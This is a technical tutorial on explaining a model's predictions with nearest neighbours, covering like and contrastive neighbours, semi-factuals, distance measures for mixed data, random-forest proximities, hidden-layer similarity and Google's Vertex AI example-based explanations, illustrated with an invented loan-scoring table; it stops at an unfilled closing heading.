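# Explaining a model's prediction with its nearest neighbours

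## What it means to explain a prediction with similar cases

One way to explain a machine-learning model's prediction is to show real cases that resemble the input, along with the model's prediction for each. Suppose a bank uses a model to score loan applications and refuses an applicant because her score is too low. If she asks why, a loan officer can show her the file of another refused applicant with nearly the same income and debt, and the file of a similar applicant who got the loan. She can see from the first file that the bank gave at least one person like her the same answer, and she can compare herself with the approved applicant to look for what made the difference.

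Researchers call this example-based or case-based explanation. It is part of explainable AI, which tries to help people understand the outputs of complex models. It is appealing largely because past cases are concrete. People can understand that a bank also turned down a similar applicant without following the model's arithmetic.

The six applicants below and the model are invented. Income and debt are in thousands. The model gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and the bank approves those who score 0.5 or higher.

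| Applicant | Income | Debt | Housing | Model score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q | 40 | 12 | rents | 0.42 | refused |
| A | 42 | 13 | rents | 0.38 | refused |
| B | 44 | 8 | rents | 0.55 | approved |
| C | 41 | 12 | owns | 0.61 | approved |
| D | 60 | 12 | rents | 0.81 | approved |
| E | 25 | 4 | rents | 0.41 | refused |

### Neighbours with the same and with a different prediction

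Applicant Q is the query, the input whose prediction is to be explained. The other five applicants form the reference set, the stored instances that a program searches for neighbours. The reference set is usually the model's training data. The program needs a distance, a function that returns a small number for similar inputs and a large number for dissimilar ones. The k nearest neighbours of the query are the k reference instances with the smallest distances to it. If we use the straight-line distance on income and debt and ignore housing, C is nearest to Q at 1.0, followed by A at 2.2, B at 5.7, E at 17 and D at 20.

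A stored case can come with two classes: its label, which is the recorded true class, and its prediction, which is the class the model outputs for it. In lending, the label might record whether a past borrower repaid, so A could have repaid every loan and still score 0.38. An explanation of the model needs her prediction, because it shows how the model treats people like Q, while her label helps show whether the model is right about them. *Towards Analogy-Based Explanations in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier, 2020) describes a simple scheme that justifies a prediction with the neighbour's label, whereas *Comparables XAI* (2026) starts from a scheme that reports the model's prediction for the similar case. Working from the predicted class also lets a method run on new inputs whose true class is not yet known, as *NObSP* (2026) does when it retrieves training samples whose contributions to a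 network's output resemble the query's.

A like neighbour is a reference instance close to the query for which the model makes the same prediction. For Q that is A. A contrastive neighbour is close to the query but gets a different prediction, as B and C do. Researchers in case-based reasoning, a branch of AI that solves new problems by retrieving and adapting solutions to old ones, call the closest contrastive neighbour the nearest unlike neighbour. For a model f, query q and distance d, it is the reference instance x that minimises d(q, x) subject to f(x) ≠ f(q). If the distance ignores housing, Q's nearest unlike neighbour is C. If the distance treats the step from renting to owning as equal to 10 thousand of income, C's distance from Q rises to about 10 and B becomes the nearest unlike neighbour. D also got the loan, but its income is 50% higher than Q's, and few people would call that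 a similar case.

A semi-factual is a case that differs clearly from the query but gets the same prediction. Aryal and Keane (2023), in *"Even if" Explanations*, give the example of a bank that would still refuse you a loan even if you doubled your stated income. They trace the idea in AI to work by Doyle and colleagues in 2004 on *a fortiori* arguments. If a system judges a patient with a moderate temperature fit to go home, a past patient with the same temperature who went home gives that judgement some support. A past patient who went home with a much higher temperature gives it stronger support, because that discharge was harder to justify.

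Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023), in *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, define the semi-factual as the farthest instance with the same prediction. Taken literally, that would often pick out an applicant with no income and enormous debts, whose refusal is unsurprising. They therefore also require the instance to lie near the decision boundary, where the model's prediction switches from one class to the other, and in the direction of the nearest unlike neighbour. Aryal and Keane ask for a difference in as few features as possible, ideally one, but real people seldom differ in so few. E's debt is a third of Q's and the bank still refused her, which sounds like a good "even if". But she also earns 15 thousand less than Q, who could fairly reply that this is why she was refused.

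### The four steps

Nearly all the methods follow the same procedure. The designer chooses a space and a distance to measure in it. The space may be the raw input features or representations, which are the vectors of activations that a hidden layer of a neural network produces for each input. A program then finds the instances in the reference set nearest to the query, filters them by prediction, and shows the result to the user.

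The search is simple but can be slow, because the naive version computes the distance from the query to every training instance. Faster techniques exist, but they do not help where the data are sparse. Poché and colleagues point out that the nearest case in a sparse region may still be far away, which makes its relevance doubtful.

Many methods skip the filter. In the loan table, without a filter and with housing ignored, Q's nearest neighbour is C, so the bank would explain a refusal by pointing to someone it approved. Poché and colleagues regard this as a major issue, because a similar example should reassure users about the decision, and one with the opposite outcome confuses them.

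The unfiltered list is still useful. Hüllermeier suggests looking at how the classes are distributed among the k nearest neighbours, because a prediction is more trustworthy when they agree and uncertain when they are mixed. Two of Q's three nearest neighbours got the loan, and her own score of 0.42 is not far below the threshold. An applicant who saw only A would not know this.

Designers also have to decide how to show the result. When the model predicts a number, such as a house price, *Comparables XAI* describes averaging the values of several similar cases, with more weight on the more similar ones. For a classification, the user usually sees the cases and has to compare them. Nugent and Cunningham (2005), in *A Case-Based Explanation System for Black-Box Systems*, warn that the distance function can contain a lot of expert knowledge that a novice lacks, so a well-chosen case may look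 irrelevant to the novice. Hüllermeier says that a user who cannot understand why two cases count as similar is unlikely to accept one as an explanation of the other.

### The assumption behind them

Explaining a prediction with similar cases relies on the assumption that similar inputs get similar predictions. *Comparables XAI* calls this the principle of similarity and describes a user who sees that two cases have nearly the same attributes and so expects the model's outputs for them to be nearly the same. The user may also expect the true outcomes to be close, which is a stronger inference because it also requires the model to be right.

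Hüllermeier thinks most learning methods satisfy the assumption well enough. A classifier that draws a boundary through the data is more likely to put two similar objects on the same side than to separate them. But he adds that some similar pairs must be separated. Any model that approves some applicants and refuses others has a boundary between the two groups, and two nearly identical applicants close to it can get opposite answers.

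A contrastive neighbour is informative because it breaks the assumption that similar applicants get the same result. Q and C have equal debts, so the possible reasons for their different results are that C earns 1 thousand more and owns her home. Housing seems the more likely of the two. But B rents, as Q does, and still got the loan, with 4 thousand more income and 4 thousand less debt, so renting alone does not rule an applicant out. Neither pair isolates a single cause, because two features differ in each.

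Lawyers in common-law systems argue in much the same way. Prajescu and Confalonieri (2025), in *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI*, note that these lawyers cite precedents with the same outcome and also cases that share many aspects but ended differently. The contrast matters because someone who asks why a bank refused her usually wants to know why it refused her instead of approving her, and examples of other refusals don't fully answer that.

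A neighbour from the same class as the case being explained also doesn't show where that class ends. Hüllermeier gives an example from a set of 172 mathematics journals sorted into quality categories. If the manager of a journal in category B is shown a similar journal in B, he may wonder whether the difference between the two is really so small, or whether it is large enough that his own journal should have been an A. Hüllermeier's remedy is an analogy between two pairs of journals. A simpler remedy would be to show the manager a similar journal from category A, so that he can compare his own with it.

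### Where the idea came from

Nearest neighbours were used to make predictions before they were used to explain them. *Nearest Neighbor Pattern Classification* (Cover and Hart, 1967) studied a rule that gives a new point the class of the nearest point already classified. Its best-known result, restated in *This Week's Citation Classic* (Cover, 1982), is that with unlimited data the rule's probability of error is at most twice the Bayes minimum. This is the error that remains even for a classifier that knows all the probabilities exactly, because the classes overlap. If the minimum is 5 per cent, the nearest-neighbour rule errs on at most 10 per cent of cases. Cover wrote that, in this sense, a single neighbour holds half of the information about the class in an infinite sample.

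*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) points out that the nearest training samples fully determine a nearest-neighbour classifier's predictions, so a user who sees the neighbours sees the actual grounds for the decision. This no longer holds when another model, such as a neural network, makes the prediction and a separate program retrieves the neighbours afterwards. In that case, we need separate evidence that the neighbours are faithful, meaning that they reflect how the model reached its prediction.

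The idea of explaining by precedent came from case-based reasoning. Nugent and Cunningham quote David Leake's 1996 argument that neural networks cannot explain their decisions and rule-based systems can offer only rules that the user may not understand or accept, but case-based systems can point to things that actually happened. Nugent and Cunningham add that the truth of such cases is rarely disputed, though they concede that their relevance can be. In *Gaining insight through Case-Based Explanation* (2009), Cunningham and Nugent reported that simply presenting the nearest neighbour had shortcomings and that systems should choose cases for their usefulness in an explanation.

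Caruana, Kangarloo and colleagues (1999), in *Case-based explanation of non-case-based learning methods*, proposed extending this kind of explanation to neural networks by using the trained model itself to measure the distance between cases. Keane and Kenny (2019), in *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks*, describe how this worked for a network that predicted deaths from pneumonia. The method recorded the hidden-layer activations for the patient in question and for every training case, then calculated the straight-line distance between the patient's vector and each of the others. The closest training cases served as the explanation. Two patients thus counted as similar if the network represented them similarly, even if their charts looked different. According to Keane and Kenny, the 1999 paper gave no detailed results and reported no trials with users, so it is better read as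 a proposal than as evidence that the method works.

In the same year, a group at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology also paired a neural network with a case retriever over the same data, using the network for accuracy and the retriever for explanation. They measured distance in the space of the input features, weighting each feature by its importance to the network. Keane and Kenny complain, with some justification, that later reviews credit only Caruana and colleagues, even though the Korean group tested several weighting schemes against each other.

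Much of the deep-learning literature gets the idea from *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016), which calls it explanation by example. Lipton's example is a tumour classified as malignant because it looks to the model a lot like certain other tumours. He distinguished transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post-hoc explanation, which extracts useful information from a trained model, and he classed neighbours as post-hoc explanation. A doctor can learn something from similar cases even if they don't show how the model works. He also cautioned that post-hoc explanations can be plausible but misleading. His method finds the k nearest neighbours among the hidden activations but doesn't check what the model predicted for them.

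### Generated counterfactuals and influence

A generated counterfactual is an artificial input, built by changing the query until the prediction changes. It might show, for example, that the bank would have approved the loan if you had asked for a shorter term. Retrieval instead finds a contrasting case among real instances. *A Few Good Counterfactuals* (2021) notes that useful contrasts, close to the query and different in only a few features, can be rare in the data. *Good Counterfactuals and Where to Find Them* (2020) reports that generation sometimes yields invalid data points. In the loan table, no approved applicant is both close to Q and different in only one respect. A generator could easily construct one, but nobody would know whether such a person exists.

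The influence of a training instance is how much a prediction would change if that instance were removed and the model trained again. An instance can be very similar to the query and have little influence. If the training data contain a thousand refused applicants much like A, deleting A would change almost nothing, however close she is to Q. Poché and colleagues explain that the usual estimate of influence resembles a nearest-neighbour search but gives extra weight to instances that the model fits badly, so outliers can dominate. *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models* (2026) ranks the entire training set by estimated influence on a prediction and picks between 1 and 25 examples to show. Such a list shows which training data pushed the model towards this output, and the examples on it need not look like the query.

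## Measuring similarity between inputs

Finding neighbours requires a rule that turns a pair of inputs into a single number, and the choice of rule can affect which case the user sees. The simplest rules compare raw features one at a time. L1 distance, also called Manhattan distance, adds up the absolute differences: d(x, y) = |x₁ − y₁| + |x₂ − y₂| + … over all the features. L2 distance, or straight-line distance, is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. On income and debt, A differs from Q by 2 and 1, so her L1 distance from Q is 3 and her L2 distance is √5, or about 2.2.

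L2 squares the differences, so one large difference counts for more than several moderate ones, and L1 and L2 can rank the same people differently. D earns 20 thousand more than Q and has the same debt. E earns 15 thousand less than Q and owes 8 thousand less. D is closer to Q under L1 (20 against 23), while E is closer under L2 (17 against 20).

L1 distance is easier to explain to the person affected. van de Velden, Iodice D'Enza and colleagues (2024) point out in *Unbiased mixed variables distance* that it is a sum with one term per feature, so a loan officer could tell an applicant how much of the distance comes from debt. L2 distance does not split up this way, and each feature contributes less to it as the number of features grows.

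### Scaling and the What-If Tool's rule

Raw distances depend on the units. If the bank recorded income in pounds and debt in thousands of pounds, A's distance from Q would be 2,000 for income plus 1 for debt, and debt would hardly matter. Even with matching units, 4,000 pounds may be a small difference in income and a large one in debt. The usual remedy is to divide each difference by a measure of how much the feature varies.

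*The What-If Tool* (Wexler, Pushkarna et al., 2019) describes a rule of this kind, used in an open-source visual program from Google Research for probing trained models. For a numeric feature, the tool divides the absolute difference by the feature's standard deviation across the dataset. For a categorical feature, the distance is 0 if the values match; otherwise, it is the probability that two random instances share a value. The tool then combines these distances with an L1 or L2 norm. L1 is the default because the designers found it more intuitive for non-experts, and they added L2 because early users asked for it.

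The penalty for a mismatch is larger when two random applicants are more likely to share a value. If half the applicants rent and half own, that probability is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. If 95% rent and the rest own, it rises to about 0.9. With five equally common categories, it is only 0.2, because most pairs differ.

Suppose the standard deviations in the bank's data are 10 for income and 4 for debt, and a housing mismatch adds 0.5 to the distance. A's L1 distance from Q is 2/10 + 1/4 = 0.45, and C's is 1/10 + 0 + 0.5 = 0.6. The distances for B, D and E are 1.4, 2.0 and 3.5. A is the nearest case, and the bank refused both A and Q.

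If we drop the scaling and code housing as 0 for renting and 1 for owning, A's distance becomes 2 + 1 = 3 and C's becomes 1 + 0 + 1 = 2. C is now the nearest case, and the bank approved her. The applicants and the model have not changed, but the case used as the explanation is now an approval instead of a refusal.

A distance measure determines how much a difference in one feature counts relative to a difference in another. Without scaling, a difference in home ownership counts as much as a difference of 1 thousand in income. Under the What-If Tool's rule, it counts as much as a difference of 5 thousand in income or 2 thousand in debt. A designer can more easily ask a loan officer whether these equivalences are reasonable than whether a standard deviation is the right divisor.

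### Gower's distance

The best-known distance for data that mix numbers and categories comes from Gower (1971), *A General Coefficient of Similarity and Some of Its Properties*. Gower wanted a measure that biologists could use to compare organisms on many kinds of characteristic. He divided each numeric difference by the feature's range, the gap between its largest and smallest values. He chose the range over the standard deviation because it was easier to calculate and because he thought a standard deviation meant little in a very mixed population. As a distance, his measure assigns 0 to a matching category and 1 to a mismatch, then averages over the features to give a result between 0 and 1. If a value is missing, the formula skips that feature for that pair.

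In the loan table, the ranges are 35 for income and 9 for debt. The three rules give these distances from Q:

| Applicant | Decision | What-If Tool's rule (L1) | Unscaled L1, housing 0/1 | Gower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | refused | 0.45 | 3 | 0.06 |
| B | approved | 1.4 | 8 | 0.19 |
| C | approved | 0.6 | 2 | 0.34 |
| D | approved | 2.0 | 20 | 0.19 |
| E | refused | 3.5 | 23 | 0.44 |

Gower's distance moves C from second place to fourth. A housing mismatch now counts as much as the difference between the highest and lowest incomes, so D ranks as more similar to Q than C does, even though D earns 50% more than Q.

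This bias towards categorical features is known. *Hybrid Density- and Partition-based Clustering Algorithm for Data with Mixed-type Variables* (2019) attributes it to categorical differences always being 0 or 1, the extremes of the scale, while most numeric differences fall in between. Van de Velden and colleagues report that, with 500 instances, a normally distributed feature contributes 0.19 on average after range scaling. A categorical feature with five equally common values contributes 0.8, about four times as much.

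The What-If Tool's rule instead gives more weight to numeric features. After division by the standard deviation, a normally distributed feature adds about 1.13 on average to the distance between two random instances. If two random instances share a category with probability s, a categorical feature adds s when they differ, which happens with probability 1 − s. Its average contribution is therefore s(1 − s), which is at most 0.25. A normally distributed feature thus contributes at least four times as much on average as any categorical one.

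The choice of distance can also be hidden in a software default. In *counterfactuals*, Dandl, Hofheinz and colleagues (2023) describe the What-If Tool's rule as a slightly adapted Gower distance. Their software package runs the same search for a contrasting case but uses the original Gower distance by default. On the loan table, the What-If Tool would return C as Q's nearest unlike neighbour and the package would return B, and a user who knew only the name of the method could not tell why.

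Outliers can also distort Gower's distance. If one applicant with an income of 1,000 thousand joined the table, the range of incomes would grow from 35 to 975, and income differences between the other applicants would contribute almost nothing to the distance. Dividing by the interquartile range, the spread of the middle half of the values, avoids this but can give some features too much weight. In simulations by van de Velden and colleagues, it made strongly skewed features contribute about three times as much as features with two separate peaks. They propose dividing each feature's differences by the average difference over all pairs, so that every feature contributes equally on average. This is a sensible starting point unless you have a reason to favour some features, such as a model that relies heavily on debt and barely uses housing.

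### Weighting the features

A weighted distance multiplies each feature's scaled difference δ by a weight w and adds the results: d(x, y) = w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + …. Fairly small changes in the weights can alter the explanation. With every weight at 1, A is Q's nearest neighbour under the What-If Tool's rule. If the weight on housing falls below 0.7, C becomes the nearest neighbour instead. If it rises above 2.6, B replaces C as the nearest unlike neighbour.

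Experts can set the weights by hand. Gower described a dispute over this in taxonomy, where taxonomists had always treated some characteristics as more important than others, while supporters of numerical methods preferred no weights at all. He noted that weights were easy to add to the formula but difficult to choose rationally. In lending, anyone can inspect expert weights, but using them assumes that the model relies on the same features as the expert, which may not be true.

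A program can instead learn the weights from labels, by choosing those that bring instances of the same class close together. It can learn distances between categories in a similar way. The Value Difference Metric treats two categories as close if the classes occur in similar proportions in both, so two occupations with similar repayment rates would count as alike. Wilson and Martinez, in *Improved Heterogeneous Distance Functions*, extended this metric to data with both categories and numbers. In experiments on 48 applications, their distances gave higher average classification accuracy than three earlier ones on the datasets that had both kinds of feature. This is good evidence that the distances suit the data, but not that they suit a particular model, which may have missed a pattern in the labels or learned a spurious one.

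The most natural source of weights for explaining a model is the model itself. The Korean group that paired a neural network with a case retriever took the weights from the network. *The Twin-System Approach as One Generic Solution for XAI* (2019) calls this arrangement a twin-system. According to the same paper, fewer than a handful of studies had seriously examined which weighting scheme describes a network best. The model can also help determine the distances between categories, such as levels of education. A program from the software company Seldon can calculate these distances from the model's predictions, from the other features or from both.

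Using a single weight per feature means treating the feature as equally important for everyone. *How Case Based Reasoning Explained Neural Networks* (2019) calls this global weighting, as opposed to local weighting, which gives each query its own weights. In the loan example, owning a home might tip the decision for Q, whose score is close to the threshold, but make no difference to D, who is well above it. The Korean group also tried local weights, but their technique trained a network to produce weights instead of predictions, so it could not explain a network that was already making predictions.

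Weighted sums also treat each feature separately. If the model's prediction depends on the ratio of debt to income, no pair of weights on debt and income will capture that exactly, so the designer would have to add the ratio as a feature.

After the search, importance scores can also show the user which features to look at first. *This part looks alike this* (2025) takes a query and its nearest prototype, a stored instance that represents many others. It scores every feature in both with SHAP, a common method for estimating how much each feature pushed a prediction up or down, then multiplies each feature's two scores. Features with a high product are important in both cases, so a user with fifty columns to compare can start with those.

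### Sharing leaves in a tree ensemble

Models made of decision trees provide a similarity measure that needs no scaling or separate weights. A decision tree applies a series of tests to an input, such as whether income is above 43 thousand, until the input reaches an end point called a leaf, which holds the tree's output. A random forest combines many trees. Leo Breiman, who introduced random forests, defined the proximity of two inputs as the proportion of trees in which both fall into the same leaf.

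Suppose a forest has three trees with one test each: income above 43, debt above 10, and home ownership. Q and A reach the same leaf in all three trees, so their proximity is 1 even though their incomes and debts differ. D differs from Q only on the income test, so their proximity is 2/3. B differs from Q on the income and debt tests, so their proximity is 1/3. B earns 4 thousand more than Q and D earns 20 thousand more, but the income test separates them from Q equally because both incomes are above the threshold and hers is not.

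Training selects the tests that help the forest predict. Aumon, Wolf and colleagues (2026) explain in *Revisiting Forest Proximities via Sparse Leaf-Incidence Kernels* that two instances can therefore stay together even if they differ in features that are uninformative for the task. *Explicating feature contribution using Random Forest proximity distances* (2018) adds that sharing a few highly discriminating features may matter more than sharing many weak ones. The measure depends on the model as well as the data, so if the bank trains a new forest, Q may get new neighbours even though no applicant's file has changed. This dependence is a strength when explaining the forest, but the bank should not present the result as a neutral fact about which applicants are alike.

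In *LeafSim*, Chizzali (2022) applied the idea to used cars. He trained a tree ensemble to predict selling prices from a dataset of roughly 100,000 cars, and the predictions were off by about 9% on average. For a BMW that the model priced at about £31,000, the ten training cars that most often shared its leaves were very similar in the features that mattered most, and their prices were in line with the prediction. The average similarity of its 50 closest cars was roughly 80%. For an electric car, a rare type in the data, even the closest matches scored below 50% and differed in brand, model and fuel. These low scores were a good reason to trust the prediction less, since the model's error rate on electric cars was about three times that on any other fuel type.

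Two hand-picked cars are too few to show that the scores track accuracy in general. Chizzali also concedes that LeafSim gives every tree the same weight, which may not reflect how every kind of ensemble works. In gradient boosting, the type he used, each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones, so some trees can change the prediction far more than others. Two cars might share leaves in many minor trees but land in different leaves in the few trees that determine most of the predicted price.

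Each tree in a random forest learns from a random sample of the training data. *Supervised similarity learning for corporate bonds using Random Forest proximities* (2022) points out that if the trees grow until every leaf contains a single class, instances in a tree's sample with different labels always end up in different leaves. Forest proximity can therefore make two nearly identical applicants look far apart just because one repaid and the other didn't, which would hide some of the contrasting cases that a user might want to see.

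One remedy is to count only the trees whose samples contained neither instance. Another variant, GAP proximity, uses the trees that were not trained on the query and divides the weight in each leaf among the training instances there, so an instance gets more weight when it shares the leaf with two others than with two hundred. *Case-based Explainability for Random Forest* (2024) uses the original measure and both variants to find explanatory cases, and describes GAP as closer to how the forest divides the data.

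### Images and text

Raw distances work best when each feature has a fixed meaning. Bilgin and Gunestas (2021), in *Explaining Inaccurate Predictions of Models through k-Nearest Neighbors*, searched for nearest neighbours in two datasets. The first describes iris flowers by four measurements in centimetres, and the nearest neighbours under L2 distance differed from the chosen flower by about a millimetre. The second, CIFAR-10, consists of small colour photographs in ten classes. When they compared a picture of a cat with the training images pixel by pixel, the nearest neighbours were a deer and two birds.

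A pixel's position indicates little about what it depicts, so the distance between two images can be large if the same object is at the top left of one and the bottom right of the other. A change in brightness can also produce a large distance. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. Brightening every value by 20 steps out of 255 gives an L1 distance of 61,440 from the original. Altering a patch of 10 × 10 pixels by 100 steps per value, which could wipe out an animal's face, gives a distance of only 30,000.

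Measures of word overlap have a comparable weakness. One common measure divides the number of distinct words that two texts share by the number that appear in either. "The bank refused the loan" and "The bank approved the loan" share three of five words and score 0.6, though they describe opposite outcomes. "They turned down her application" could describe the same refusal as the first sentence, but it shares no words with that sentence and scores 0.

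Some distances are designed for particular kinds of data. An overview from DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, includes structural similarity for images, which compares local patterns of light and contrast, and step-by-step distances for time series. For images and text, though, designers more often measure distance between a model's internal representations. According to the documentation for PAIR's *What-If Tool*, its default distance calculation leaves out any feature whose value is unique to each instance, such as an encoded image or a long text. Unless the user supplied a different distance, the nearest photograph would be the one with the most similar accompanying data, regardless of what it showed.

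### Searching every instance

Exact search, or a full scan, computes the distance from the query to every reference instance and keeps the k nearest instances. With n instances and p features, it takes about n × p feature comparisons per query. For 100,000 loan applications with 50 features each, that is 5 million comparisons, which an ordinary laptop can do in well under a second.

A full scan is enough for most tabular data when users ask about one case at a time. Wexler and colleagues estimate that their tool can load about 100,000 rows with 10 to 100 inputs each on a standard laptop, but only about 2,000 images of 78 × 64 pixels. These limits reflect memory rather than search speed. The scan always finds the true nearest cases under the chosen distance, and it lets designers change the weights or switch from L1 to L2 without rebuilding an index. To filter by prediction, the program has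 to run the model once on every reference instance and store the results, which can take longer than the search if the model is slow.

The amount of computation becomes a problem when there are many queries. Comparing each of 100,000 applications with every other one means about 5 billion pairs. With leaf similarity, the program can skip any two instances that never share a leaf and still get exact results, because their similarity is zero. Aumon and colleagues store only the leaves that each instance reaches and compare only instances that share at least one. Under standard forest settings, the time and memory needed grow almost in proportion to the number of instances instead of its square, and they report exact results for hundreds of thousands of instances on ordinary processors. Other distances don't offer that shortcut, so for many millions of long vectors designers usually use an approximate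 search, which is much faster but can miss some of the true neighbours.

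## Similarity in hidden layers, predictions and gradients

Distances on raw inputs work badly for photographs and sentences, and they reflect the model only if their weights come from it. The alternative is to compare the model's hidden-layer activations, output scores or gradients for each input. The gradients show how training on an example would change the model.

### Searching a hidden layer

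Caruana and colleagues proposed the basic procedure, which compares the query's activations at a hidden layer with those of every reference instance. The program can compute and store the reference activations in advance. ResNet-18, one of the image classifiers that *NObSP* examines, reduces the 150,528 numbers in a 224 × 224 pixel colour photograph to 512 at the penultimate layer, the last hidden layer. If the owner retrains the network, the program must recompute all the activations, because activations from different networks are not comparable.

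Designers often choose the penultimate layer because the distance between two inputs' representations there limits how much their class scores can differ. In a standard classifier, the final layer computes the score for class c as s_c = w_c · h + b_c, where h is the penultimate representation, w_c is a vector of connection weights and b_c is a constant. Two inputs with the same h get the same scores, even if the inputs look different. If their representations are h and h′, their scores for class c differ by w_c · (h − h′), which cannot exceed the length of w_c times the distance between h and h′. Earlier layers offer a weaker guarantee, because each later layer can magnify a small difference.

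Google Cloud's *Introduction to Vertex Explainable AI* gives a less formal reason for using the layers nearest the output, which is that they have usually learned something meaningful. It advises users to try a few layers and keep the one whose neighbours most often share the input's class or look sensible. Both criteria are practical, but matching classes favours late layers, which tend to lose the differences between members of a class. Keeping the layer whose neighbours look sensible favours examples that a person would have picked, even if the model relies on something else.

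Nearest neighbours in a hidden layer can also help explain a mistake. *How Case Based Reasoning Explained Neural Networks* describes a network that reads a handwritten 6 as a 0. The nearest training images in the network's hidden space are labelled 0 but look like 6s. A user can guess that these untidy zeros caused the error, and can check by removing them and retraining the network.

### Measuring the distance between representations

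The program also needs a measure for comparing two activation vectors. L2 distance works as it does on raw features. The dot product multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds the results: a · b = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …. Cosine similarity divides the dot product by the lengths of both vectors, cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖), so it depends only on the angle between them. It is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

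Rescaling every vector to length 1 makes cosine similarity, the dot product and L2 distance give the same neighbour ranking, because the dot product then equals the cosine and the squared L2 distance equals 2 − 2cos(a, b). Without rescaling, the rankings can differ because the dot product and L2 distance also depend on the vectors' lengths.

One weakness of cosine is that it depends on where zero lies. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine of 0. Adding 1 to every entry gives (2, 1) and (1, 2), which have a cosine of 0.8, although the L2 distance between them has not changed. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) shows a large effect of this kind in a related task, matching individual neurons to the concepts they detect. Adding 1 to every activation in a network that classifies birds cut the score for cosine from roughly 0.9 to below 0.05 but did not affect the other measures. The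 paper argues that this counts against cosine, since a neuron's average activation has no functional importance and the next layer's constants can offset it. A neighbour search can avoid the problem by subtracting each unit's average over the reference set before computing the cosine.

Some units also vary more widely than others, so some designers divide each unit's value by its standard deviation, as the What-If Tool does with income and debt. In its retrieval experiment, *NObSP* standardises each entry and then rescales each vector to length 1.

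### Weighting activations by their contribution

Standardising puts all the units on the same scale, but some may strongly affect the final layer's output while others barely affect it. *Twin Systems for DeepCBR* (2021) describes a method that Kenny and Keane introduced in 2019 to account for this. The method multiplies each penultimate activation by the weight that connects it to the predicted class. It then searches for training cases whose products, called feature contributions, are close to the query's.

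Suppose a network's penultimate layer has two units, with connection weights of 2 and 0.1 to the predicted class. The network predicts the same class for the query and for two training cases, X and Y.

| Case | Activations | Contributions | Class score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 3, 5 | 6, 0.5 | 6.5 |
| X | 3, 1 | 6, 0.1 | 6.1 |
| Y | 1, 5 | 2, 0.5 | 2.5 |

Y is closer to the query than X when plain activations are compared, with an L2 distance of 2 for Y and 4 for X. Comparing contributions reverses the order, with a distance of 0.4 for X and 4 for Y, because X differs from the query only in a unit that hardly affects the prediction, while Y differs in the unit that largely determines it.

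The contributions plus the constant equal the class score, so two cases with similar contributions have similar scores and reach them through the same units. For cases with the same predicted class, the method is equivalent to using a weighted distance, d² = w₁²(h₁ − h₁′)² + w₂²(h₂ − h₂′)² + …, with weights taken directly from the network. These weights depend on the predicted class, so a unit can have a large weight when the network predicts "cat" and a very small one when it predicts "truck".

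An older method weights the input features instead. *The Twin-System Approach as One Generic Solution for XAI* describes how Nugent and Cunningham made many altered copies of the query, ran the network on each and fitted a linear model to the predictions. They then used its coefficients to weight the features in the search for neighbours. This gives each query its own weights and needs no access to the hidden layers, but it requires many extra runs of the network, and the weights depend on how the copies are altered.

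Kenny and Keane make the strong claim that a case-based system can stand in for the entire network. *Twin Systems for DeepCBR* reports that using contributions brings the retrieval system's predictions closer to the network's, and treats this as evidence that the system has captured how the network decides. The agreement is encouraging, but two systems can give the same answers for different reasons. The weights also cover only the last step of the computation, so they show that the first unit mattered a great deal for the query above, but not why its activation was 3.

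### Google's Vertex AI

Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform for machine learning, offers neighbour search in a hidden layer as a commercial service called example-based explanations. The user uploads a TensorFlow model, names a layer and supplies the instances to search. The service does not support decision trees or models from other frameworks, such as PyTorch. Google Cloud deprecated Vertex Explainable AI, which includes the service, on 16 March 2026 and plans to shut it down a year later.

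Google's documentation illustrates the service with a model that sorts photographs into birds and planes. The model classifies a dark silhouette of a bird as a plane with high confidence, and the nearest training images are silhouettes of planes. Google Cloud concludes that the training data need more bird silhouettes. If the neighbours had mostly been birds, the company would have suggested a more complex model, reasoning that the data were already rich enough.

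This is a sensible way to look for the cause of an error, but the neighbours only suggest an explanation. The planes might also share a pale sky or a centred object with the query. The owner could test the explanation by adding bird silhouettes, retraining the model and checking whether the error disappears. The alternative diagnosis needs a further check, because "mostly birds" describes the neighbours' labels, not the model's predictions. If the model also mistakes those birds for planes, the problem affects a whole group of images. If it classifies them correctly, the query may lie just across the decision boundary.

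#### Approximate search

By default, Vertex AI groups similar vectors into the leaves of a shallow tree and searches only the leaves that look most promising for the query. It also uses compressed versions of the vectors, so each comparison takes less computation. Google Cloud's *Configure example-based explanations* gives the default settings as 1,000 vectors per leaf and 5% of the leaves per query. With a million stored images, the program would search about 50 of 1,000 leaves, or 50,000 images.

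If the true nearest neighbour is in one of the other 950 leaves, the program cannot return it. A later step recalculates the distances for the best candidates more accurately and reorders them, but it cannot add a case that the search never reached. The user also gets no warning. The sample response in Google's documentation lists an identifier and a distance for each neighbour, and a list with a missing case would look just as complete.

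Missing the nearest neighbour is often harmless. If the program returns the second most similar plane silhouette instead of the most similar, the diagnosis stays the same. A miss matters more when the user wants the nearest case with a different prediction, because only one or two such cases may be close to the query. The designer can estimate the risk by running a full scan on a few hundred queries and counting how many of the true neighbours the fast search found. If it missed too many, the designer can set Vertex AI to search a larger share of the leaves or scan everything.

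Users can also restrict the results by tag. Google's example allows only cases with certain disease labels, and another setting limits how many cases with the same tag can appear. A designer who stored each instance's prediction as a tag could request only neighbours with the same prediction, or only contrastive ones with a different prediction.

#### The default measure

If a user writes a full search configuration without naming a distance measure, the program uses the dot product and, by default, doesn't rescale the vectors. It can then rank another vector above an exact copy of the query. For example, a query with the representation (3, 4) has a dot product of 25 with its copy and 90 with the vector (30, 0), so the program would rank (30, 0) as more similar. Cosine similarity gives the copy 1 and the other vector 0.6.

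For users who want cosine similarity, Google Cloud recommends rescaling vectors to length 1 and using the dot product, because this gives the same ranking and its search is optimised for dot products. Its sample configurations use squared L2 distance. Both choices avoid the problem, so mainly users who leave the distance setting blank are at risk.

### Similar predictions

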